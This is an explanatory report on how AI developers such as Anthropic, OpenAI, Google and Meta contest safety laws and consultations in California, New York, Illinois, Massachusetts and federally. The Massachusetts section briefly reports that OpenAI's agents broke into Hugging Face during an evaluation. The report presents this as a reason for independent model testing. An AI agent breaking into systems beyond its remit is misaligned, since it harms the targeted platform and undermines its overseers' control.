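# How AI developers contest safety rules, and the channels they use

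## What counts as a safety rule, who makes it, and how a developer can object

On 18 November 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom published an expert panel's proposal to let state officials order the immediate shutdown of an AI system when the company behind it refuses to contain a danger, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language report, describes different proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI had sent him in letters a month earlier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted the state's attorney general to be able to ask a court for a pause. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wanted the law to require developers to build shutdown mechanisms and use them.

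California has enacted none of this. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has announced that he will seek legislation. Much of the argument over AI safety takes place at this early stage, over texts that do not yet bind anyone, so *safety rule* here means any law, regulation, code, standard or pledge that aims to reduce harm from AI systems, whether or not it is binding. A *developer* is a company that trains AI models, not a bank or hospital that only uses them. *Frontier developers* make the most capable models, and laws usually identify them by the computing power used in training, by revenue, or by both. To *contest* a rule is to object to it, seek an exemption from it or try to change its content, openly and through a recognised procedure, which excludes quiet non-compliance.

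In the United States, most legislative activity on AI is in the states. Congress has so far not regulated the technology, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports more than 600 AI bills in 47 states. The European Union has a single law for all its members, the AI Act of 2024.

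### Where the rules come from

A statute has the most force. A legislature writes it, it binds everyone it covers, and a breach can bring a fine or a court order. Newsom signed SB 53, California's statute on frontier models, in 2025, and it took effect in 2026. It requires developers within its scope to publish a *safety framework* (a company's own policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards), report certain critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. As enacted, the law lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation. An executive order is a different instrument, although news reports often treat the two alike. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the September order behind the shutdown proposal, gave instructions to state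 agencies and imposed no new duty on any developer.

Congress delegates much of the technical detail of regulation to federal agencies, which turn broad statutes into specific requirements. In US federal usage, "rule" and "regulation" both mean a binding requirement that an agency issues to carry out a statute (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026). An agency can't go further than its statute allows, and Congress sets the penalties for breaking a rule. Because there is no general federal law on frontier models, agencies have had little legal basis for issuing binding safety rules for them.

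The EU's *code of practice* for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for such models. Independent experts drafted the code under the European Commission's AI Office, and developers and many others commented on the drafts. Departing from the code is not in itself an offence, but a company that breaches the underlying duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

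Technical standards work in a similar way, though different people write them. The European standards bodies draw up *harmonised standards* at the Commission's request, in committees where industry experts do much of the drafting. The first under the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management for high-risk AI systems, and the EU's Official Journal cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses it is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. Other providers must prove compliance some other way.

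*Voluntary commitments* are public promises that no statute requires. Companies write them alone or negotiate them with a government, as the leading US labs did with the self-policing accord they signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Governments also issue nonbinding guidance. On 16 October, three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of advanced AI. Breaking a promise usually damages only a company's reputation, but it can also lead to a lawsuit. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. By late November, no court had decided those claims, as Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin noted. A statute can also make a promise enforceable, as SB 53 does by making a large frontier developer liable for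 departing from the safety framework it wrote for itself.

### Defeating a rule, escaping it, rewriting it

A developer defeats a rule when a bill dies in committee, a governor vetoes it, or a court strikes down the law. Congress can also displace many state laws at once with a federal law, which is called *preemption*. "Floor preemption" leaves stricter state laws in place.

An exemption leaves the rule in place for everyone else. A company might ask for a higher size threshold, a carve-out for one type of model, or credit for complying with another jurisdiction's regime. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI made an argument that leads toward an exemption. It wanted duties to follow actual control over each operation, because a developer cannot always switch off independent copies of an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on other people's servers. The argument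 is technically sound, and the panel concedes the difficulty in its own report. OpenAI's proposal would also relieve the original developer of responsibility for some of the copies that are hardest to recall.

A company can accept that there will be a rule but try to change its content. In Massachusetts, for example, a Senate bill would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Ya Libnan reported in September that Anthropic backed the bill and OpenAI backed a narrower version, but that OpenAI might still change its position.

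These aims overlap. If a legislature raises a threshold far enough, it exempts everyone, and a sufficiently narrow definition of "incident" can leave a reporting duty in force with nothing to report. A company's requests on individual clauses are therefore better evidence of its aim than whether it calls itself a supporter or an opponent.

Developers also contest rules as too weak. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The rules would include testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further. He suggested that Congress consider mandatory audits, evaluators embedded in the labs, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before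 a company may use a new model to develop the next one. He also wanted the government to have authority to block training or releases. He argued that only a legal mandate can ensure that every company complies, as quoted in *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), another Axios reprint. On the same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with labs proving their safeguards before each new threshold. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that both companies pointed to their own recent decisions to pause testing and releases.

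David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan *regulatory capture*, the bending of regulation towards the interests of the industry it governs. A more modest reason for caution is that a general call for regulation commits a company to very little until specific rules are written. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found a variety of proposals without clear rules. OpenAI appealed to Congress in the same month that it was backing the narrower bill in Massachusetts, and the two positions are compatible.

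### The channels

The procedures open to a developer differ in who can use them, when they can be used, and how much the public sees. The table includes *super PACs*, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

| Channel | Who may use it | Stage | Is the argument public? | Must the decision-maker answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
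| Letters, testimony and lobbying on a bill | Anyone; paid lobbyists generally register | Before the vote or the governor's signature | Testimony and many letters are; private meetings are not | No |
| Request for information | Anyone | Before a government has proposed any rule | Usually | No |
| Notice and comment | Anyone | Between an agency's proposed and final rule | Yes, with few exceptions | Yes, if the comment is significant |
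| Drafting of an EU code of practice | Developers and other registered participants | While experts write the drafts | Drafts are; much of the feedback is not | Not individually |
| Standards committee | Experts whom national standards bodies appoint | From first draft to final vote | Mostly not | The committee handles comments from national bodies |
| Voluntary commitment | The developer, sometimes with a government | Before signing, and at every revision | The text is; the negotiation rarely is | No |
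| Request for an exemption or waiver | A company that the rule covers | Usually once the rule exists | Varies | Only if the rule provides for it |
| Campaign money, including super PACs | Companies and individuals, within election law | Before an election | Advertisements and most donors are | No |
| Lawsuit | A party that the rule injures | Usually after adoption | Mostly | Yes, a court must rule on claims properly before it |

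Only two rows, notice-and-comment and lawsuits, involve a firm duty to give reasons, and both channels come after a text has been written. A developer arguably has more room to shape a rule earlier, in a private meeting on a bill or in a standards committee, where nobody has to tell the public why a clause changed.

### Notice and comment, step by step

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how US federal agencies make binding rules. The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, setting out its legal authority and the text or substance of the proposed rule. Anyone may then comment in writing, commonly for 30 to 60 days, and most agencies post the comments publicly on regulations.gov. The agency considers the comments, then issues a final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days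 later. The procedure does not apply to military and foreign affairs, most guidance documents, or cases where the agency can show good cause for skipping it.

Courts have added a requirement that agencies respond to significant comments, roughly those that would call for a change in the rule if they were right. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal air-pollution rule because the agency had probably failed to give a reasoned reply to an objection from the comment period. A company that comments is therefore both trying to persuade the agency and preparing for a possible lawsuit. The agency must reply but doesn't have to change the rule, and by one count that Tran and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of agency references to comments come with no change to the binding text.

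Like this procedure, a *request for information* has a notice, a deadline and a file of submissions. But there is no proposed text to support or oppose, and the agency doesn't have to reply or ever propose a rule. Tran and colleagues studied both kinds together, in 40 federal files on AI that had drawn 13,698 comments. They had to use freedom-of-information requests for 146 comments that were not publicly available. Newsom's consultation was similar to a request for information, but at the state level. The federal Act does not apply to a governor, and he did not have to reply to Anthropic or OpenAI.

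Legislators have still fewer obligations to a company that lobbies on a bill. They may adopt its wording without saying where it came from, or leave its letter unread, and a court will not strike down a statute because the legislature ignored an objection. But the company can seek more from a legislature, which can decide not to regulate at all, than from an agency carrying out a statute, which often cannot.

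If persuasion fails, a developer can seek judicial review. The judge decides whether an agency stayed within its statute and reasoned adequately, or whether a statute violates the constitution, but doesn't decide whether the rule is wise. A statute might violate the constitution through *compelled speech*, which is speech that the government forces someone to make and that the First Amendment restricts. Because timing matters, a company will often ask first for a *preliminary injunction*, an order that suspends enforcement while the case continues. The California panel evidently anticipated this, since its shutdown order would stay in force while courts hear the developer's appeal, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Anthropic's proposal would instead have a judge decide before the pause.

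Advocacy groups, like developers, use the courts. In November 2026 four groups sued five AI companies in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

### The treaty position

All these channels lead to national, state or European decision-makers, but there is also one treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. Once in force, it legally binds only the parties that ratify it. Under its published terms, it enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins when five parties, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it.

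On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories: the EU and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the EU, which is not a member state of the Council of Europe, had ratified the Convention, on 15 May 2026. At least four more ratifications were needed for it to enter into force. Even if all four had arrived the next day, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027, so in December 2026 it binds no one as a party. China, India and Russia have not signed.

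The Convention covers public authorities and private firms acting on their behalf, as SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* explains. For other private activity, each party must address the risks but may choose how. Norway and the EU declared that they would apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private actors, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures". In every case a developer's duties would come from domestic law. Article 3 also lets a party leave out activities that protect its national security interests, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. It excludes national defence entirely, along with most research and development on systems not yet available for use, where a frontier developer does much of its riskiest work.

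The common statement that there is "no binding AI treaty" is therefore true in that no general treaty on AI is in force, but wrong if it means that states have never agreed on a binding text. Even if the Convention entered into force, it would not by itself give frontier developers a common rule, because it sets no capability limits or tests for models and leaves so much to each party. When Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on human control of AI in November 2026, he was asking for something that no existing treaty provides.

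## Letters on state bills: California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. The California Senate passed it 32–1 in May. Most of the industry's opposition came that summer, while the bill was in the Assembly, much of it in letters. Several of these letters are public, as are successive versions of the bill, so readers can compare what a company requested with what legislators then changed.

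### What the bill required

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) took on a developer's duties only if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to the governor, required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. A developer could not release a model, or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from chemical,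 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it. It also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

SB 1047 would have required an independent auditor to check each developer's compliance every year from 2026. The bill also required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general and barred them from retaliating against employees who reported dangers. Operators of large computing clusters had to find out whether a customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model intended to do so.

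The version that Assembly members considered in June had harsher enforcement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and fines of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Court orders to stop or delete a model required harm or an imminent threat, but fines did not. The committee still considered the requirements "not onerous", because they applied only to very expensive models and broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

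### What the companies asked for

Google and Meta both sent letters about SB 1047 in June. Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging tech policy, told Assembly members and the governor's office that the bill would undercut innovation and do little about known risks (Korte and Gardiner, 2024, *Big Tech and the little guy*). Google also warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, Local News Matters reported.

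Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, complained in a five-page letter of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because there were no established benchmarks for the safety testing the bill required. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* also quotes his complaint about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so it had more to lose from such obligations than a company that kept its models on its own servers.

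The argument about benchmarks had merit. The June text required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a company can't easily know whether it has met that standard if experts haven't agreed on a test. But a month earlier, at the Seoul AI summit, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to publish frameworks for assessing severe risks even though they lacked the same tests, and the bill mainly added a penalty for getting those assessments wrong.

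A coalition of trade associations made a fuller case about open models in its later request for a veto. CCIA's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024) objected that a developer would be liable for harm from a model that someone else had built on top of the developer's own, whatever that third party did. (CCIA is the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta.) Wiener had answered Meta briefly in June: "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing." Both statements were broadly true, but neither addressed liability. In August, legislators narrowed that liability to harm that the developer's own model had caused or materially enabled. Under the final text, a developer was still expected to take reasonable care over copies whose safeguards other people had removed. This would have been difficult for a company that had published its weights,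 so CCIA's claim was exaggerated but had some basis.

The letters don't reliably show which provisions the companies accepted. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote at length but said little about the protections for whistleblowers. The companies may have accepted those protections, or they may have been reluctant to oppose a popular clause in public.

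On 21 August, after the bill had changed considerably, OpenAI wrote to Wiener opposing all of it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models (OpenAI, 2024). He wrote that weapons risks are a matter of national security and that the people who understand them work in federal agencies. He warned that states would compete for those few specialists and produce a patchwork of laws, and that companies and engineers might leave California. He accepted that states could legislate on matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

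Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly right, as Kwon had objected to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols but hadn't asked for any changes to the wording. His point about expertise was good, but his alternative was weak. The three federal bills he said OpenAI supported dealt with the US AI Safety Institute, research computing and education, and none would have put a safety duty on developers.

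Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom about the same problem on the same day and reached a different conclusion. He conceded that national security risks might in theory belong at the federal level, but he doubted that Congress would act in time (Anthropic, 2024), and as of December 2026 it has not acted.

### Anthropic's requests and the amended text

Anthropic had already taken a different approach from the others in a "support if amended" letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood but promised to support it if legislators made all the changes it requested. If they made only some, it said it "may or may not" support the amended bill.

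The main change Anthropic sought was to delay most enforcement until harm had occurred. The state would require developers of models costing over $100 million to publish a safety protocol, but let them decide its contents. Before any harm, it would punish little more than failing to have or follow a protocol, or making false statements about it. It would otherwise step in only against imminent catastrophic risks. If a catastrophe happened and a poor protocol had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that no court would blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist's use of it, because the manufacturer can't prevent the misuse, but that a developer can train a model to refuse and so has a duty to try.

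Anthropic resisted enforcement before harm occurred because of its own experience. Senior staff had spent months on the company's safety framework, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. A state agency with less experience could easily require the wrong precautions. But deterrence is hard to rely on because liability comes after the event. A company may not be able to pay for mass casualties, and one that doubts the risk has little reason to prepare for it. Anthropic acknowledged that sceptics could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril", but that choice would also endanger other people.

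Legislators amended the bill on 15 August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors (in California, outside groups that promote a bill), lists the changes. The table compares these changes and the final text with Anthropic's main requests.

| Anthropic's request | The bill after the amendments | Adopted? |
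|---|---|---|
| Before harm occurs, enforce only against missing, ignored or misrepresented protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines only where a violation caused harm or an imminent risk; the attorney general could still seek court orders under the whole bill | Partly |
| Make the quality of a protocol a factor in judging whether a developer took "reasonable care" | The bill listed it as a factor | Yes |
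| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing state agency took over its most important tasks | Mostly |
| Remove the duty to charge uniform prices for models and computing | Removed | Yes |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed | Yes |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the new regulator | Developers had to publish it and also send it to the attorney general | Mostly |
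| Stop requiring detailed test plans before training | Developers had to record specific tests before deployment instead | Mostly |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new at $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, with no percentage | Partly |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage as a remedy | The bill no longer named deletion, or any substitute | Partly |
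| Remove customer checks for sellers of computing power | Kept | No |
| Exclude authorised military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and delete the catch-all category | No such exclusion; catch-all kept | No |
| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees, and to false statements or breaches of the protocol | Lighter duties for contractors, but the protection still covered their staff and reports of unreasonable risk | Mostly not |
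| Extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days | 72 hours, according to AGORA | No |

Amodei called the outcome "halfway" between Anthropic's version and the original. He told Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain of this, and he did not ask Newsom to sign it. He still worried about court orders before any harm had occurred and about the state's new power to issue binding rules for auditors.

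The evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill is unusually good, because Wiener confirmed it. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes him as saying he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry". The Los Angeles Times (2024) also reported that he connected the changes with Anthropic's concerns. The amendments came just over three weeks after the letter, and some of them match it closely.

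Anthropic was not the only influence on the amendments. On 18 June, five weeks before its letter, the Assembly committee had recorded Wiener's commitment to keep working on the enforcement and whistleblower provisions. Calvin attributed the removal of the uniform pricing requirement to startups as well as larger companies. Not every change favoured developers. The June text would have required outside audits from 2028, but the final text required them from 2026. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that Wiener acknowledged the amendments did not contain everything stakeholders had requested.

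### The veto

The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes 30–9 the next day. Along with developers, several Democratic members of Congress from California opposed the bill. They had asked Newsom to veto it if it passed, and after the August amendments the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker that it still had "substantial problems". OpenAI had cited these politicians in its own letter.

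On 29 September Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly to its threshold based on cost and computing power. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the bill's focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted adaptable regulation based on empirical evidence.

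Newsom's veto gave Google, Meta and OpenAI the result they wanted, but his reasons were not those in OpenAI's letter. He rejected the idea that California has no role in the national security side of AI, and said a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress didn't act. His point about small models is an argument for a law with wider coverage, which no developer had requested. His emphasis on adaptability is closest to the letter from Anthropic, which had leaned towards the bill.

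Private influence is still possible, since a veto message is a public justification and meetings with a governor's staff leave little trace. The letters show that the companies asked for a veto or opposed the bill, but not that they caused the veto. There is also reason to doubt that the size threshold was decisive, because a year later Newsom signed a law that uses one.

### What survived in California, New York and Illinois

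That law was SB 53, also by Wiener, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, has no shutdown requirement, and does not require sellers of computing power to check their customers. Newsom may have been less concerned about a size threshold once the duties attached to it were lighter.

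New York and Illinois then passed their own laws on frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315 (summarised by the lawyer's blog Terms.Law, 2026).

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as agreed | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety protocol or framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, with measures described "in detail" | Yes |
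| Mandatory independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yearly |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of development cost, then 30% (June 2024 version) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Takes effect | Never | 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |

SB 53 holds developers to the frameworks they write and penalises false statements about them, which is close to the first half of what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. Before releasing a model, a large developer must also publish its assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose any role outside evaluators played. Companies that already put this information in the technical documents accompanying their models comply by doing so, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*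 (2025). The law goes beyond Anthropic's letter by requiring large developers to report to a state agency, normally every three months, on catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

SB 53 omits the second half of Anthropic's proposal, which would have made a developer share liability for a catastrophe to which its weak framework contributed. Anthropic had called this the core of its plan. Amodei had warned in August 2024 that, with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. Anthropic still endorsed SB 53, saying it would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed (Anthropic). OpenAI asked Newsom for an exemption that would treat companies as complying with California's rules if they followed certain federal or European arrangements.

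In its 2024 letter, Anthropic asked for an incident-reporting deadline of 15 days, but Wiener kept it at 72 hours. A year later, SB 53 adopted 15 days. That match isn't enough to credit the letter, because it doesn't show who proposed the new deadline, and there is no statement from Wiener about it like the one he made in August 2024. Anthropic has since supported the New York and Illinois laws, both of which use 72 hours, so it evidently didn't regard the longer deadline as essential.

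New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul held it for almost as long as state law allowed while the technology industry lobbied against it. She first proposed replacing nearly the whole text with that of California's law. Legislators resisted, and she signed on condition that they pass amendments the following year. The amendments removed the ban, cut the fines by 90%, and replaced a threshold based on computing costs with California's revenue test. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's and gained an office to oversee compliance.

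Industry lobbying very probably contributed to the changes, given its timing and their direction. But Hochul also had another reason to copy California, since companies would otherwise face different rules in the two states. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the resulting law, but a super PAC network backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out to defeat Alex Bores, who had sponsored the bill in the Assembly.

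According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the most pro-regulatory state bills had failed to gain traction, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act fit that pattern well. Illinois's SB 315 fits less well because it brought back the yearly independent audit that had disappeared with SB 1047. Both Anthropic and OpenAI backed SB 315.

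OpenAI's position changed considerably between 2024, when it opposed SB 1047 because it was a state bill, and 2026, when it supported an Illinois bill with mandatory audits. The bills differ, since the Illinois bill leaves out SB 1047's fines based on a model's cost. OpenAI may also have decided that similar state laws were the best substitute for a federal one, which fits its position in Massachusetts.

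### Massachusetts: how often to test, and what

Under a proposal in Massachusetts, large AI developers would hire evaluators to look for catastrophic risks every four months. The proposal was part of a much larger economic development bill. Anthropic and AI safety groups supported the proposal, while Google and OpenAI opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, citing a 3 September 2026 report in The Information.

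On 18 and 19 August, OpenAI wrote to the legislators negotiating the Massachusetts bill and urged them to copy Illinois instead, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). OpenAI accepted outside audits but not the independent model evaluations in the bill, which is why some news reports describe it as an opponent of the bill and others as a supporter of a narrower one.

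An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own framework without finding out whether the framework was any good, whereas an evaluator tests what the model can do. A developer may also release several models between one yearly audit and the next. The proposal came weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. That attack strengthened the case for having outsiders examine the models themselves.

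OpenAI also has a reasonable case. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, so nobody knows yet how well they will work, and a second state that inspected different things on a different schedule would create the patchwork of state rules that OpenAI warned about in 2024. Few organisations are qualified to test frontier models for catastrophic risks, and they might not be able to test every large developer's models properly three times a year. Anthropic itself argued in 2024 that testing methods were too immature for the law to prescribe. Its support for a fixed four-month cycle suggests that it now thinks the methods are better, the risks are more pressing, or both.

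When Shopifreaks described the dispute on 5 September, the provision was before a conference committee, which reconciles the two chambers' versions of a bill. The committee could drop the evaluations and still pass the rest of the package, so legislators could satisfy Google and OpenAI without casting a separate vote against AI safety.

### A veto request and a rival ballot measure

CCIA asked Governor Newsom to veto California's SB 1047, and he did. It also asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, but the governor signed it. Looking only at California could therefore lead someone to overestimate CCIA's influence.

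CCIA also led a coalition against AB 1064, a 2025 California bill to restrict companion chatbots for children. CCIA (2025) thanked legislators for their amendments in August but remained opposed, partly because it considered the wording vague. Newsom vetoed the bill that October, and the dispute moved to ballot measures, which a governor cannot veto. California allows citizens and companies to put a proposed law directly to voters if they collect enough signatures. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had supported AB 1064, proposed a measure with similar aims, and OpenAI responded with its own.

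A rival ballot measure can do more than a letter of opposition. If California's voters approve two conflicting measures, the one with more votes prevails, so a company can defeat a strict proposal by offering a milder one that more people vote for. The threat of an expensive contest also gives both sides a reason to negotiate. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media agreed to merge their proposals.

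## Comments to government consultations: the 2025 AI Action Plan and California's 2026 order

A consultation can come before any text exists, which lets a company propose the rule itself instead of reacting to someone else's draft, as companies mostly did in the disputes over state bills. On 6 February 2025 the White House published a request for information on a national AI Action Plan. President Trump had ordered the plan two weeks earlier, in an executive order that also told agencies to find and undo Biden-era policies that hindered American AI. More than 10,000 comments arrived by mid-March.

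### What four developers asked the White House for

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all sent submissions. Much of what they wrote concerned energy, government purchasing and copyright, but each company also took positions on safety rules.

| Developer | Remove or relax | Keep | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | State laws on frontier model security, for companies that cooperate with the federal government | Tiered export controls on chips, with more countries in the top tier; fair use for AI training | A voluntary federal partnership on testing and security |
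| Anthropic | Obstacles to building power supplies and to government use of AI | The US AI Safety Institute; export controls on chips | Federal testing for national security risks; tighter chip controls; stronger security at AI labs |
| Google | State laws on frontier models; export rules that burden US cloud companies | Copyright exceptions for AI training | One federal framework |
| Meta | State AI laws | Freedom to publish and export open models | Official confirmation that training on public data is fair use |

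OpenAI made the most specific proposal on state law. In its submission of 13 March, it counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. It proposed that developers voluntarily give the federal government access to their models and share what they had learned about security, through a single point of contact overseen by the Commerce Department. In return, developers would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security.

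OpenAI relied on federal expertise, as it had in its letter against SB 1047 seven months before, and a test that draws on classified knowledge is probably worth more than a state filing. But the trade was unequal, because companies would gain legal protection from state laws while their own cooperation remained voluntary. OpenAI did not propose a federal safety duty to replace the state duties it wanted to displace. The figure of 781 bills also overstated the burden, since most of them had nothing to do with frontier model security and legislators pass only a small fraction of the bills they introduce.

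Google wanted federal law to preempt state AI laws, without offering anything in exchange. It also argued that a developer often can't see or control how customers use its model, so responsibility for misuse should usually fall on the company that deploys it. Meta was mainly concerned with open models, and argued that if the United States restricted them, developers abroad would build on Chinese ones instead.

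Anthropic predicted that extremely capable systems could arrive by late 2026 or 2027, and concentrated on what the government would need by then, including staff and classified computing facilities to test models for dangerous capabilities. It did not ask for relief from state laws. It also disagreed with Google about the "diffusion rule", a regulation from the last days of the Biden administration that sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips. Google considered the rule a disproportionate burden on American cloud providers, while Anthropic wanted to tighten it for countries in the middle tier.

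### What the White House adopted

The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. It recommends more than 90 actions for federal agencies and does not bind developers.

The plan told agencies that hand out AI-related funding to consider a state's regulatory climate and to limit funds where state rules might make the money less effective. It also said that the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta had requested much more, but only Congress could have given them full preemption, and the Senate had voted down a moratorium on state AI laws three weeks earlier.

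The plan included the voluntary part of the trade OpenAI had proposed, but no legal protection for companies that took part. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, would evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers. This part of the plan also suited Anthropic, which had asked the government to keep the institute and expand federal testing.

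Meta got a strong endorsement of open models. The plan did not address copyright, although Trump said in a speech the same day that AI companies could not be expected to pay for everything their models learn from. Anthropic got a recommendation for stricter enforcement of chip controls, including checks on where chips end up. But the administration had announced in May that it would scrap the diffusion rule, and days before the plan came out it agreed to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip Anthropic had wanted to restrict.

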